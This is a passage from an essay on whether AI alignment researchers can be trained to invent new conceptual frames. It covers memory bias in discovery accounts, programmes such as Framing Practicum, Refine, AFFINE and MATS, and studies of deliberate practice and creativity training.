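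Other people's contributions are especially easy to forget. In a laboratory that studied HIV, about 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person. If alignment researchers work in a similar way, their origin accounts will tend to give the originator too much credit and conversation too little. Hubinger's silence about the 2018 programme's exercises is also harder to interpret, since a useful exercise could be forgotten as completely as the postdoc's analogies were.

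Scientists may also add steps to their accounts of a discovery afterwards. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two drew on anything outside biology. The speakers used both to explain something, and neither led to a hypothesis. He suspects that some famous far-fetched analogies, such as the snake in August Kekulé's story about the benzene ring, played no part in the discoveries. Scientists may have used them later to explain the result. Janus's comparison of a language model to the laws of physics could have helped produce the frame, or Janus could have added it later to explain the frame.

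Dunbar had a tape of what the group said at the meeting, and within a week the postdoc had forgotten much of it. He tested the memory of only one discovery in detail, though, and a tape misses whatever people think in private.

### Darwin's memoir and notebooks

Charles Darwin's recollection of arriving at natural selection held up much better. He wrote the main narrative of his autobiography in 1876, according to the preface to *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958). He recalled that in October 1838, fifteen months into his systematic enquiry, he "happened to read for amusement" Thomas Malthus's essay on population, and that it struck him at once that the struggle for existence would tend to preserve favourable variations.

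Historians long debated when Darwin first read Malthus and how much the essay influenced him. Herbert's *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* explains how the 1967 publication of lost pages from Darwin's notebooks was settling the matter. On 28 September 1838, Darwin wrote that the pressure of population was like "a hundred thousand wedges" forcing living things into the gaps in nature. The date shows that he later gave the wrong month for reading Malthus. Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838* adds that he may also have misremembered how sudden the revelation was.

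Thirty-eight years later, Darwin remembered the right book and was only slightly wrong about the date. He was also right that the book mattered, since the Darwin Correspondence Project records that he abandoned an earlier theory, based on reproduction, after reading it. How much luck contributed is harder to judge. "Happened to read for amusement" suggests luck, but the American Museum of Natural History's *A Theory by Which to Work* describes him as always reading widely in search of new ideas. By the time he read the book, he had also filled much of three notebooks on how species change. Darwin wrote that he was well prepared to appreciate its point, so his own account supports both immersion and luck.

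Books, meetings and dates leave records that other people can check, as do Hubinger's internship and summer programme. Nobody can check in the same way whether a particular conversation made the difference, and Dunbar's postdoc and Maier's volunteers were wrong about what had influenced them.

### The people who have no story to tell

Even if people's memories were accurate, origin stories would still have a selection problem, because only some people get to tell them. Suppose 1,000 researchers immerse themselves in alignment hoping to produce an influential frame, and 100 of them also do exercises.

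| | Immersion alone | Immersion and exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Successes | 9 | 2 |
| Failures | 891 | 98 |

Exercises doubled the chance of success, but an interviewer who talks to all eleven successful researchers will hear nine of them credit immersion alone. Those nine are the majority only because nine times as many people worked that way. The interviewer would naturally conclude that immersion works and exercises matter little, because the 891 people who immersed themselves just as thoroughly and failed write no origin stories. Counting them shows that 99 out of 100 people who relied on immersion alone produced nothing influential.

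The interviewer could not correct the mistake by listening more carefully. The ratio between the two kinds of story is

9 / 2 = (900 / 100) × (1% / 2%),

and the interviews reveal only the left-hand side. If 200 people had done the exercises, with a 1% chance each, the exercises would have been useless and there would still have been nine stories of one kind and two of the other. If 400 had done them, with a 0.5% chance each, the exercises would have halved the chance of success and the interviewer would have heard the same eleven stories.

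Survivorship bias can make practice look either more or less useful than it is, because whatever most people did will tend to be common among those who succeeded. Suppose 900 researchers do exercises and have a 1% chance of success, while 100 don't and have a 2% chance. Nine of the eleven who succeed will then describe their exercises, even though the exercises halved their chances. Few alignment researchers seem to have done exercises aimed specifically at producing frames, so for now their origin accounts are more likely to understate the value of practice than to overstate it.

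Faulty memory can add to the distortion. If one of the two successful researchers who did exercises forgets them, or credits immersion because it is the usual explanation, ten of the eleven stories will be about immersion alone.

Dunbar's study is open to a version of this objection. He concluded that a willingness to take risks united the creative scientists he observed. But he had deliberately chosen eminent scientists and did not compare them with obscure ones, many of whom may have taken similar risks.

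### What would make the evidence better

Dated drafts and messages are the most practical remedy for misreporting, because people wrote them before knowing which ideas would succeed. Without such documents, readers might still believe that the worry behind mesa-optimization began with the 2019 paper. Drafts can also leave out ideas. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which people gave different answers in writing than aloud, apparently because they judged and censored themselves as they wrote. Recordings of research conversations would preserve more, if researchers were willing to make them.

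Interviewers could also ask sooner, ideally within hours. They would do better to ask what someone thought or said on a particular occasion than how that person generally comes up with ideas. They could have an outsider guess the answers, then give extra weight to details the outsider could not have supplied. To guard against hindsight bias, researchers could write down how promising an idea looks when they first have it. The odds Turner gave Pope's idea in 2022 are valuable because he published them long before anyone could know how the idea would turn out.

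The simplest remedy for survivorship bias is to interview people who tried to produce a frame and failed. If they immersed themselves as deeply as the originators did, immersion alone can't be enough. These interviews would be distorted too, because people who know that their idea went nowhere may remember having doubted it all along. The interviewer would also have to find people who failed and decide which of them had really tried.

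A researcher who fixes a cohort in advance doesn't have to search for the failures afterwards. Dunbar did this by choosing projects that were just beginning. He followed four in the laboratory where he taped the discovery, and neither he nor the scientists knew which would succeed. Two led to discoveries, one failed, and one had made no significant progress by the time he stopped collecting data. In alignment, a training programme's list of participants can serve as the cohort, provided somebody follows all of them. To test exercises fairly, the organisers would still have to assign the exercises at random.

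Rare successes are a further difficulty. In the example, two of the 100 people who did exercises succeeded. If exercises made no difference and each of them had a 1% chance, the probability of two or more successes would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100(0.01)(0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 26%,

so even a complete record of everyone's efforts would not settle the matter. A study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. That is probably more people than have ever done conceptual alignment research. Researchers who want to test exercises on a realistic scale therefore have to measure something more common than influence, such as how highly independent judges rate the participants' frames, provided that the judges can recognise good ones early.

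## Exercises and programmes that tried to teach frame-making

A few people have tried to teach frame-making directly, and several have written about what went wrong. Their methods range from half-hour exercises at home to a month-long programme at a Czech chateau. None of the attempts had a comparison group, so they can't establish whether training works, but they do show which parts of frame-making people have managed to turn into exercises.

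### Practising with known frames

Wentworth began *Framing Practicum* in 2021 to train people to notice where a mathematical tool applies, which he considers the hard part of using one. He describes each frame as a trigger followed by an action. The trigger is a pattern that the tool fits, and the action is to ask the questions and make the approximations that come with that tool. In each post, a Challenge trains the trigger and a Bonus Exercise trains the action.

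The model case of stable equilibrium is a marble in a round bowl. It rolls back to the bottom when pushed, unless the push sends it over the rim. The Challenge asks for three examples of stable equilibrium that don't resemble any the reader has seen before. The examples needn't be useful or even correct.

One participant suggested the number of tabs open in a web browser. When there are few, this person happily opens more, and when the titles become hard to read, closes a batch. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the count tends towards 20 and the person closes half of any excess each day. If today's count is *x*, tomorrow's is

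20 + ½(*x* − 20).

After a day of heavy reading that ends with 60 open tabs, the count falls to 40 the next day, then 30, then 25, approaching an equilibrium of 20. The Bonus Exercise asks what would move that equilibrium and what one can ignore. The heavy day hardly matters a week later, but a wider screen, on which 30 titles stay readable, would raise the count permanently. Someone who wants fewer tabs can therefore ignore busy days and look at what sets the equilibrium.

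In *MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth gives two reasons why such exercises might help. People who hunt for unfamiliar examples may build a better template for recognising the next one. They also run into borderline cases, which force them to work out what the concept requires. One participant offered the weight of a heavy rock as an example. Somebody noticed in the discussion that mud caked on the rock would fall off, but a piece broken off would not grow back, so the rock returns to its old weight after gaining weight but not after losing it.

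Another participant found the Challenge much easier after realising that they could choose what to count as part of the system. For example, lunch reaches a stable equilibrium of empty plates and full stomachs if cooking is outside the system, but a restaurant that restocks its kitchen needs a different model. Choosing that boundary is part of both making and applying a frame, which is the best argument that the skill might carry over from applying frames to making them.

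The argument against is that frame-making starts with an object and looks for a concept that fits it. *Framing Practicum* supplies the concept and has readers look for places where it fits. Janus started with GPT-3, a strange new object that several familiar concepts seemed to fit, and made progress by noticing that none of them did. The Challenge never rewards the answer "nothing I know fits this", and people who have learned to see stable equilibria everywhere might be slower to give it.

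Deliberate practice requires correction, and the exercises also provide little of it. Wentworth promised to upvote every complete answer by default, even if parts of it were wrong, and to remove unkind comments even if they were valuable. That is a sensible way to get nervous people to post publicly, but they learn little about which of their examples were good.

One participant, AllAmericanBreakfast, did go on to make a new frame. In October 2021, they wrote an instalment of *Framing Practicum* on "semistable equilibrium", roughly when a system's many parts keep moving while the whole looks stable from a distance. A reader called the frame bizarre, meaning it as praise, and said they had never thought about anything quite like it, though they found the name slightly wrong. This is the kind of result Wentworth hoped for. But it is a single case, the new frame is close to the one the exercise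 had taught, and the participant may have been able to make it without the exercise.

### Fifty ideas at a time

LessWrong's "babble challenges", which ran in autumn 2020, trained people to produce many ideas. The name comes from a model of creative thinking in which people first "babble" possibilities and then "prune" them. The task in the first challenge was to list 50 ways to send something to the moon, however silly.

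*The Trouble With Babbles* points out that people can easily meet the quota without being creative. A participant could propose jumping to the moon from a high platform, then from a high ladder, then from the top of a human pyramid. In the example used earlier, each idea had a 2.5% chance of becoming influential. Fifty independent ideas of that quality would give a 72% chance of at least one success. If the fifty were ten versions each of five ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 12%. One proposed remedy was to require at least ten categories as well as 50 ideas. A commenter replied that anyone who tried to finish the list would find it easier to change theme than to keep inventing new ways to jump.

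A participant raised a harder objection, distinguishing shallow problems from deep ones. Listing ways to reach the moon is a shallow problem if they don't have to work, because thousands of answers will do. A blank Sudoku grid also has far more than 50 solutions, but someone who fills it in at random will soon get stuck, because every entry restricts the others. Making frames seems more like filling in the grid, since a definition has to fit many cases at once. The organiser replied that deep problems still need small bursts of invention, in which a person holds the constraints in mind and uses the same basic ability to babble within them. Neither had evidence about whether practice on one kind of problem helps with the other.

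The organiser also considered a challenge for pruning, but he wanted exercises in which people could clearly tell whether they had succeeded. Counting fifty ideas is easy, but judging them is harder because the best ideas for new companies often look bad at first, and he feared that a pruning exercise would reward people for sounding like pundits. The babble challenges therefore trained people to generate ideas, the half of the process in which feedback is easy to give.

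Some participants found the habit useful. One later used it to list 74 topics for a discussion in half an hour, though the topics turned out to answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Public interest faded quickly, from 114 comments on the moon challenge to 12 on a challenge five weeks later about stable and cooperative institutions.

### An apprentice and a set of workshops

*Framing Practicum* grew out of daily conversations between Wentworth and Aysajan, a business school academic who had posted on LessWrong asking to be someone's apprentice. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), Wentworth argues that much of a researcher's skill is hard to put into words. Teachers may not notice they have it, so a student has to pick it up by watching, trying and getting feedback, ideally every day. Wentworth had planned to choose at random among applicants with basic technical skills,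 because he would learn little about the training from someone exceptional, but Aysajan's post came first. He thought the post showed unusual boldness, and worried slightly that this would make the result harder to repeat.

Wentworth chose no outcome measures because he expected success to be obvious, but it wasn't. When a reader later asked how the experiment had gone, he replied that he had wanted Aysajan to practise on hard problems outside alignment, but that this had never properly got going. He thought he should have assigned problems instead of letting Aysajan choose them. He had also used framing exercises to teach technical material before noticing that Aysajan lacked the more basic habit of keeping a concrete example in mind.

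Wentworth later ran training for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established researchers. He had already tested about half of the exercises with Aysajan. *MATS Models* describes the version he ran in summer 2022. Participants said they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he did not know how often they should repeat the workshops, or whether the workshops taught lasting skills at all. He had three weeks for training and thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with abilities like his own.

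In one workshop, the "game tree of alignment", a group plays something much like Christiano's builder-breaker routine, then looks for recurring obstacles. Wentworth hopes this will save newcomers years of work on unimportant problems. As evidence, he says that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived by different routes at ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, and that Christiano got there within months of adopting builder-breaker. But Wentworth picked these three successful researchers because they agreed. A student who ends up at the same problem as the teacher may also have absorbed the teacher's frame rather than learned to make one.

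*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is a daily record, kept by a participant named Rohan, of the training that followed in late 2022. The training ran online for six weeks, four days a week, usually for about an hour a day. The exercise closest to frame-making concerned boundaries. The alignment researcher Andrew Critch had argued that utility theory, the mathematics of preferences, lacks a concept for the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define such a boundary mathematically. Everyone then took one group's definition, looked for mistakes in it, defined the idea of control it relied on, and asked what would go wrong if people depended on the definition to keep an AI contained.

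Rohan had never thought of trying this and was surprised by how easily interesting ideas came, although nobody thought they had found the right definition. Whewell believed there was a method for this kind of clarifying work, and here a beginner could do some of it within an hour. Critch had already identified what was missing.

Rohan seems to have got less from the more open tasks. When asked to imagine instruments that would do for alignment what telescopes did for astronomy, Rohan came up with little of interest. In another session, participants had to invent and prove a conjecture about an intuitive concept, and Rohan couldn't think of a suitable one in time. Wentworth commented that this was the one workshop he had really got wrong. He said many people had made a concept precise without claiming that anything followed from it, and he should have stressed that a conjecture assumes some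 properties in order to derive others.

### Refine and its target

Refine had the most ambitious aim of these attempts. Adam Shimi, who had earlier called the mesa-optimization paper a classic, ran it at Conjecture from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted to produce researchers who, like Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth, had radically different agendas of their own.

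Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that no existing approach would solve alignment and that the field needed people attacking it from many more angles. Most newcomers trained under established researchers and absorbed their assumptions about what the problem is. Those who worked alone got almost no feedback. Refine was meant to avoid both problems by giving participants a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would criticise any approach without steering people towards his own.

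He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for people with access to strange ideas, and then for people who knew about alignment. The five he chose spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how researchers come to know things about alignment. For the remaining ten weeks, they generated ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, its limits and what was interesting about its mistakes. They then either dropped the idea and wrote it up, or pursued new directions that came out of the discussion.

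A few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi scored its results as zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones, and another was still developing theirs. One had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

Refine missed its main target completely, in its organiser's judgement, but all five participants said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants had ended with a deep understanding of the problem, though some of the feedback was negative and some participants had worked in alignment before the programme.

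Shimi blamed a "lack of optimization" at every stage. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, where he would not find linguists or sociologists. He thought he should have tried harder to recruit people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with working independently, generated their own ideas, and changed their minds after mistakes. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. He also thought the programme should have begun with a broad survey of the field, explicit exercises, and practice in finding flaws in models of alignment.

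These explanations point to different remedies. If Refine failed because it admitted the wrong people, a better version would mainly be a better filter, and its success would be little evidence that frame-making can be taught. *The Apprentice Experiment* argues against relying on filters. If each of Shimi's four traits occurs independently in one applicant in ten, only one applicant in 10,000 has all four. By contrast, training someone in four skills takes at most about the sum of the times needed for each. That is a strong reason to prefer training if the traits can be trained, but nobody has shown that the ability to generate one's own ideas can be.

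Shimi planned no second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to others, and he preferred to work on that question himself.

### What five participants can show

More than a year later, another researcher wrote that Shimi had been too hard on Refine. On this view, three months was clearly too short, and even a perfectly run programme should expect very few new directions, with variations on existing approaches being the usual form of success. The arithmetic supports this. If each participant had a 5% chance of producing a radically different agenda, the chance that none of the five would do so was

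0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

A programme with a 5% success rate would therefore normally produce a result like Refine's, and a 5% rate would be a remarkable achievement in this field.

It hardly rules out much higher rates either. The highest success rate that five failures leave open at the 95% level (one-sided) is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05,

or about 45%. Refine might have been useless, or nearly half of such participants might have succeeded, and the outcome alone can't exclude either. Knowing how rare influential frames are makes the high figures implausible, but that knowledge doesn't come from Refine. To rule out even a 5% rate in the same way, an organiser would need 59 participants in a row without a success, which is about twelve cohorts of this size.

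The defence also makes a programme harder to evaluate, because organisers who expect almost no successes even when everything goes well can't learn much from a cohort that has none. A commenter suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. Before the programme began, Shimi had recruited five researchers, including Hubinger and Wentworth, to judge the work of at least some participants. To make use of their judgments, he would have needed comparable ones about people who had not taken part.

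### AFFINE

AFFINE held a month-long seminar for thirty people at Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its organisers drew the opposite conclusion from Shimi about targets and promised almost no new research. In their funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they put the cost at about $180,000 and considered it "very likely" that nobody would produce a clearly promising research output or direction, even if the seminar led to a year-long fellowship. They wanted people who understood the problem deeply enough to attempt it, explain it to governments or start organisations.

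AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* told applicants they would study existing topics and teach them to one another. Afterwards, AFFINE described the seminar as focused on finding frames. The organisers link teaching to finding frames by arguing that teaching a subject forces people to reorganise how they think about it. Participants used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. Mentors also gave talks and individual advice, but the organisers thought there were too few good mentors for everyone, and that having one does not encourage people to take initiative.

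Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher who later served as a mentor, had criticised the proposal for lacking any model of what makes people good at alignment research. When he taught, he found it hardest to get people to try the hard problem. They would turn instead to a tractable side issue or to linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the project, replied that understanding existing work shows people which lines of thought fail and why. He said the organisers would put a lot of effort into teaching the skills Mayer meant, but did not expect most participants to acquire them.

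Something like Mayer's difficulty appeared anyway. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it. In a comment on AFFINE's retrospective, one participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing presentable work. The participants had some reason for their disbelief, since the call for applications had said that about ten of them would be selected for the year-long fellowship if money allowed.

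A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and each was still in touch with about seven others. AFFINE's organisers treat these figures with some suspicion. Their real aim was for participants to hold the whole problem in mind without worrying about results, and they write, "We can't measure that". They believe it happened, and point to how often participants filled and refilled the whiteboards.

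Full whiteboards show that people talked, which may well be valuable, but they are weak evidence that anyone learned to make frames. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic, which is a reason not to rely on the ratings either. Even a clear success could not be credited to any exercise, because it might have come from the immersion of living for a month with other people who care about the problem.

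The organisers plan to state the seminar's purpose more clearly, open with the hard problems and the gaps in existing models, schedule less of the time, and run workshops on research skills such as builder-breaker. According to AFFINE's request for further funding, they also intended to follow up the participants, study Wentworth's MATS training and try out workshops on volunteers. They received a $10,000 donation for this preparation and scheduled a second seminar for January 2027. They appear to have published nothing further about what the thirty participants have gone on to do. Even if none of them ever produces an influential frame, a success rate of up to about 9.5% would still be possible, by the same test that gave an upper limit of 45% for Refine.

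### The case for apprenticeship

MATS has grown into the main alternative, and it relies on the close supervision that Shimi and AFFINE were trying to avoid. MATS's *Program Overview* describes a ten-week research phase in which each participant spends one or two hours a week with a mentor and exchanges messages in between. Those who show promise get about four more months. The January to April 2027 programme will last twelve weeks, pay $6,400 a month and have mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

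Students in such a programme work on a question that somebody already considers worth asking, and someone who knows the subject corrects them. This suits skills where a mentor can recognise a mistake when it happens, and it produces results that a funder can see within months. Shimi complained that students also inherit the mentor's frame. Both descriptions are probably right, and how much the inheritance matters depends on whether the field needs new frames more than it needs people to work within existing ones.

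If frame-making is one of the skills that Wentworth thinks people can learn only by watching an expert, the best training available should be an apprenticeship with someone who makes frames. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, now mentors at MATS with Alex Cloud. Each of them meets every student for about 45 minutes a week, and one student praises how easily people there can have many ideas and change direction. That is more contact than many mentors offer, but far less than the daily exposure Wentworth had in mind. After working with Aysajan and the MATS teams, Wentworth concluded that about three people working full-time in the same room get much more done for the same amount of his attention.

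Readers of Shimi's post-mortem asked for statistics on how many conceptual researchers MATS and similar programmes had produced, but he knew of none. A participant in the first MATS cohort, in 2021 and 2022, remembered it as more open-ended than later ones. Shimi expected MATS to adopt some of what he had learned. He was less sure that MATS would reach people from very different backgrounds, and thought another programme, PIBBSS, might. PIBBSS, which recruits from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, opened its first winter fellowship in Cape Town in November 2026.

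### What a programme would have to measure

To test whether people can learn frame-making, an organiser could describe an unfamiliar phenomenon that none of the taught frames fits well, then ask participants to say which distinctions existing descriptions miss, define a new concept and derive questions from it. Asking for more examples of stable equilibrium would test only what *Framing Practicum* teaches. Judges should mark each step separately, because Rohan's experience suggests that people might improve quickly at defining concepts but hardly at all at noticing missing distinctions. They should not know who had taken the course.

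Participants would also need a comparison group, which AFFINE was well placed to provide. Bagiński and Roberts reported in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that so many people applied for the chateau that they added a remote version on the same dates. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading if the organisers gave the chateau places to the stronger applicants. But they could list everyone good enough to attend, choose among them by lottery, and give everyone on the list the same task before the seminar and again a year later.

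A lottery of that kind would test the seminar as a whole, including the influence of the other participants and the whiteboards. To find out whether exercises add anything to immersion, the organisers would have to bring everyone to the chateau and give exercises to only half of them, while the rest spent the same hours reading and talking. On AFFINE's scale, such a study could reliably detect only a large effect. With 30 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations in the judges' marks. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it would need about 64 people in each group, or the participants of four or five seminars. It would be cheaper to start with the workshops that AFFINE meant to try out on volunteers.

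## Experiments on practice and creativity training

No alignment programme has yet had a comparison group, but psychologists have studied for decades how violinists, chess players and athletes practise, and have run well over a hundred controlled trials of creativity training. Although none of this research involved teaching people to make frames, it suggests what practice needs to be effective and how far its benefits spread, and each step of frame-making can be compared with those findings.

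### What deliberate practice requires

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, took their conditions for effective practice from earlier research on learning. The learner has to try to improve at a task that suits what he or she already knows, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the same task or similar ones. For complex skills, a teacher should ideally diagnose each learner's errors and set exercises to correct them. Without adequate feedback, they wrote, even highly motivated people improve very little.

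Ordinary work seldom meets these conditions. A batter in a three-hour baseball game may get 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two might test a particular weakness. With a practice pitcher, he could bat several hundred times in the same period. People can therefore do a job for years and still fall far short of what they could achieve. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of typesetters with about ten years' experience, who improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when offered bonuses for doing so.

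The typesetters were still well below their best after a decade of immersion, which is a reason not to rely on immersion alone. Conceptual researchers have even fewer chances than the batter to learn from their attempts. A researcher who finishes one frame a year will make fewer attempts in a career than the batter gets pitches in a couple of weeks of games.

Ericsson and colleagues placed original contributions in a separate, final phase of a career, when people go beyond what their teachers know. They did not claim that practice of this kind produces new ideas. They also thought that people had to master existing knowledge first, and cited a study of 120 leading nineteenth-century scientists, who on average published their first work at 25 and their greatest at 35. Hubinger fits this view poorly, because he was still an undergraduate when he began working on mesa-optimization.

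### How much practice explains

In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to see how closely people's accumulated practice correlated with their performance. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in performance that differences in practice account for. After slight corrections in 2018, the share was 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions, and 14% across all the studies.

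Professions are the closest of these categories to research, but the figure for professions comes from only seven results covering 321 people, in jobs such as computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and selling insurance. Macnamara and colleagues suggested that practice may be less well defined in such jobs, and that some participants may have started with more knowledge than others.

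They had also predicted that practice would matter more in predictable activities, because earlier experiments had found that training works better there. In the original analysis, practice accounted for 24% of the variation in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. A runner can rehearse almost exactly what will happen in the race, while a pilot may face a different emergency from the ones rehearsed. Someone making a frame can rehearse even less than the pilot, because the task is to deal with something that existing descriptions don't fit.

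These percentages don't measure how much practice helps a given person. If every violinist in an orchestra had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, differences in practice would explain none of the differences in their playing, even though none could have joined the orchestra without it. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) stress this distinction in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, giving the example of a student who could remember 7 random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. Exercises could therefore help nearly everyone who tries them even if practice explains little about who is best. A high percentage would not prove that practice works either, because people tend to give up things they do badly, so the more talented may practise for longer.

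### The dispute over what counts

In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) objected that the meta-analysis had counted the wrong activities, including hours spent in lectures and watching sport on television. They define deliberate practice as individual training by a qualified teacher who sets a goal the student can picture, with immediate feedback and chances to make repeated, revised attempts. They call solitary practice without such a teacher "purposeful practice".

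Ericsson and Harwell kept only results in which people had practised alone or under individual supervision to improve a skill that researchers could measure reliably. This left 14 results, with an average correlation of 0.54, so practice accounted for 29% of the variation. They then allowed for errors of measurement. They put the reliability of people's estimates of their own practice at 0.6 and that of the performance measures at 0.8, where 1 would mean no error. The corrected correlation is

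0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78,

which raises the share to 61%. Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of such estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the share is about 46%.

Hambrick and colleagues also accused Ericsson of changing his standards. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including his own study of darts players, which he had used elsewhere as evidence for deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Harwell classed eight results as deliberate practice, seven of which came from studies he had rejected in 2014. A 2018 reanalysis by Miller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 for practice they classed as deliberate and 0.21 for other practice, but Hambrick and colleagues said many of the studies did not meet Miller's own criterion.

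Neither side has much evidence about work that resembles frame-making. No study of a profession met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria. Of their 14 results, 13 came from games, music and sports, and one came from a spelling competition. They found that practice correlated with performance almost as strongly without a teacher (0.51) as with one (0.56). This is encouraging for people who want to practise frame-making, because nobody has yet shown that they can teach it and learners will largely have to direct themselves. However, the comparison used only six results of one kind and eight of the other, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for teachers.

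### Which steps could be drilled

Practice also needs someone who can judge the results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came from a school sceptical of expert intuition, and Gary Klein from one impressed by it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus that decision-making expertise emerges only under certain conditions.

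The table applies these requirements to the steps of frame-making. The exercises in it are suggestions, and most of them are untested.

| Step | A task to repeat | Source of quick correction | What the correction misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Read documents written before a known frame and say what they blur together | The frame that came later | Good distinctions that nobody has made yet |
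| Naming | Name an unfamiliar concept | Strangers guess what the name means | Whether the concept needs a name |
| Defining | Write a definition that sorts a set of cases | A partner looks for cases it sorts wrongly | Whether the definition captures anything important |
| Distinguishing | Split one problem into two | A case in which one is solved and the other isn't | Whether working on them separately helps |
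| Winning adoption | Explain the frame to a newcomer | The newcomer applies it to a fresh case | Whether researchers change what they work on |

Defining comes closest to meeting the conditions. A partner can often find a counterexample within minutes, and the writer can revise the definition and try again. Before the mesa-optimization paper came out, a partner looking for awkward cases might have pointed out that its definition of an optimizer didn't settle whether a deep Q-network was one. Naming would be almost as easy to practise. Asking a few strangers would probably have shown in an afternoon that "inner optimizer" misled people.

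Distinctions are also quick to check. Hubinger's maze, for example, is enough to show that inner and outer alignment are different problems. But finding out whether a distinction is useful takes much longer.

Noticing a missed distinction is the hardest step to practise. Exercises based on old documents would give quick feedback, but a student who noticed something real that nobody has named would be marked wrong, even though the exercises are meant to develop that ability. Students who already knew the later frame would only have to remember it, so teachers would need cases from subjects their students don't know. It is also unclear whether practice in one field would help in another, since missed distinctions in optics, telephone engineering and AI may have too little in common.

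Drills like these could make people better at producing frames that are clear, consistent and well named but turn out to be useless. Christiano's sense of which vague stories will hold up is easier to trust than a prediction of which frame will matter in ten years, because he can test a story by making it precise. A researcher who makes such a prediction has to wait a decade for one piece of feedback, and may see only a few such cases in a career.

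### What creativity training improves

Trials of creativity training can show more directly whether exercises cause improvement, because many compare people who took a course with people who didn't. Researchers usually measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In a typical test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, and researchers score the answers for number, variety and rarity.

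*The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (Scott, Leritz and Mumford, 2004) combined 70 studies and found an average improvement of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 75% of untrained people. The gain was 0.75 for divergent thinking and 0.84 for solving novel problems, but only 0.35 for creative products such as stories or designs. The more successful courses taught specific thinking skills and rules of thumb, with realistic exercises from the relevant subject.

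These averages were probably too high. Scott and colleagues included studies without a control group and gave small studies as much weight as large ones, even though the average gain was 1.00 in the small studies and 0.35 in the large ones. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, included only studies with a control group. They searched for work up to June 2022 and found 169 studies with 18,486 participants. The average gain was 0.53.

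They then looked for publication bias, the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often. Published studies had an average gain of 0.58 and unpublished ones 0.38. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains, but this pattern was clear only among published studies, as expected if journals were rejecting small studies that found little. Four methods of correcting for the bias gave estimates between 0.29 and 0.32. A variant of one method gave 0.14, which was not clearly different from zero, but Sio and Lortie-Forgues discounted it because it tends to underestimate effects when studies vary as much as these did. With a gain of 0.3, the average trained person would do better than about 62% of untrained people.

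Weak designs could have inflated even the corrected figure. In 74 of the studies, researchers assigned existing groups such as school classes to the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. In 110, the control group carried on as usual, so the gain may have come from the novelty of doing something different rather than from the course itself. Only one study was preregistered, meaning its researchers recorded their plans in advance. Fewer than 10% of the studies were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.3.

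Haase, Hanel and Gronau's *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults* looked at a wider range of methods and also found an average gain of 0.53. Complex training courses, meditation and exposure to other cultures did best, with average gains of 0.66. Exercises had no obvious advantage over new experiences, but the comparison is rough because different studies tested each.

### From a test score to a frame

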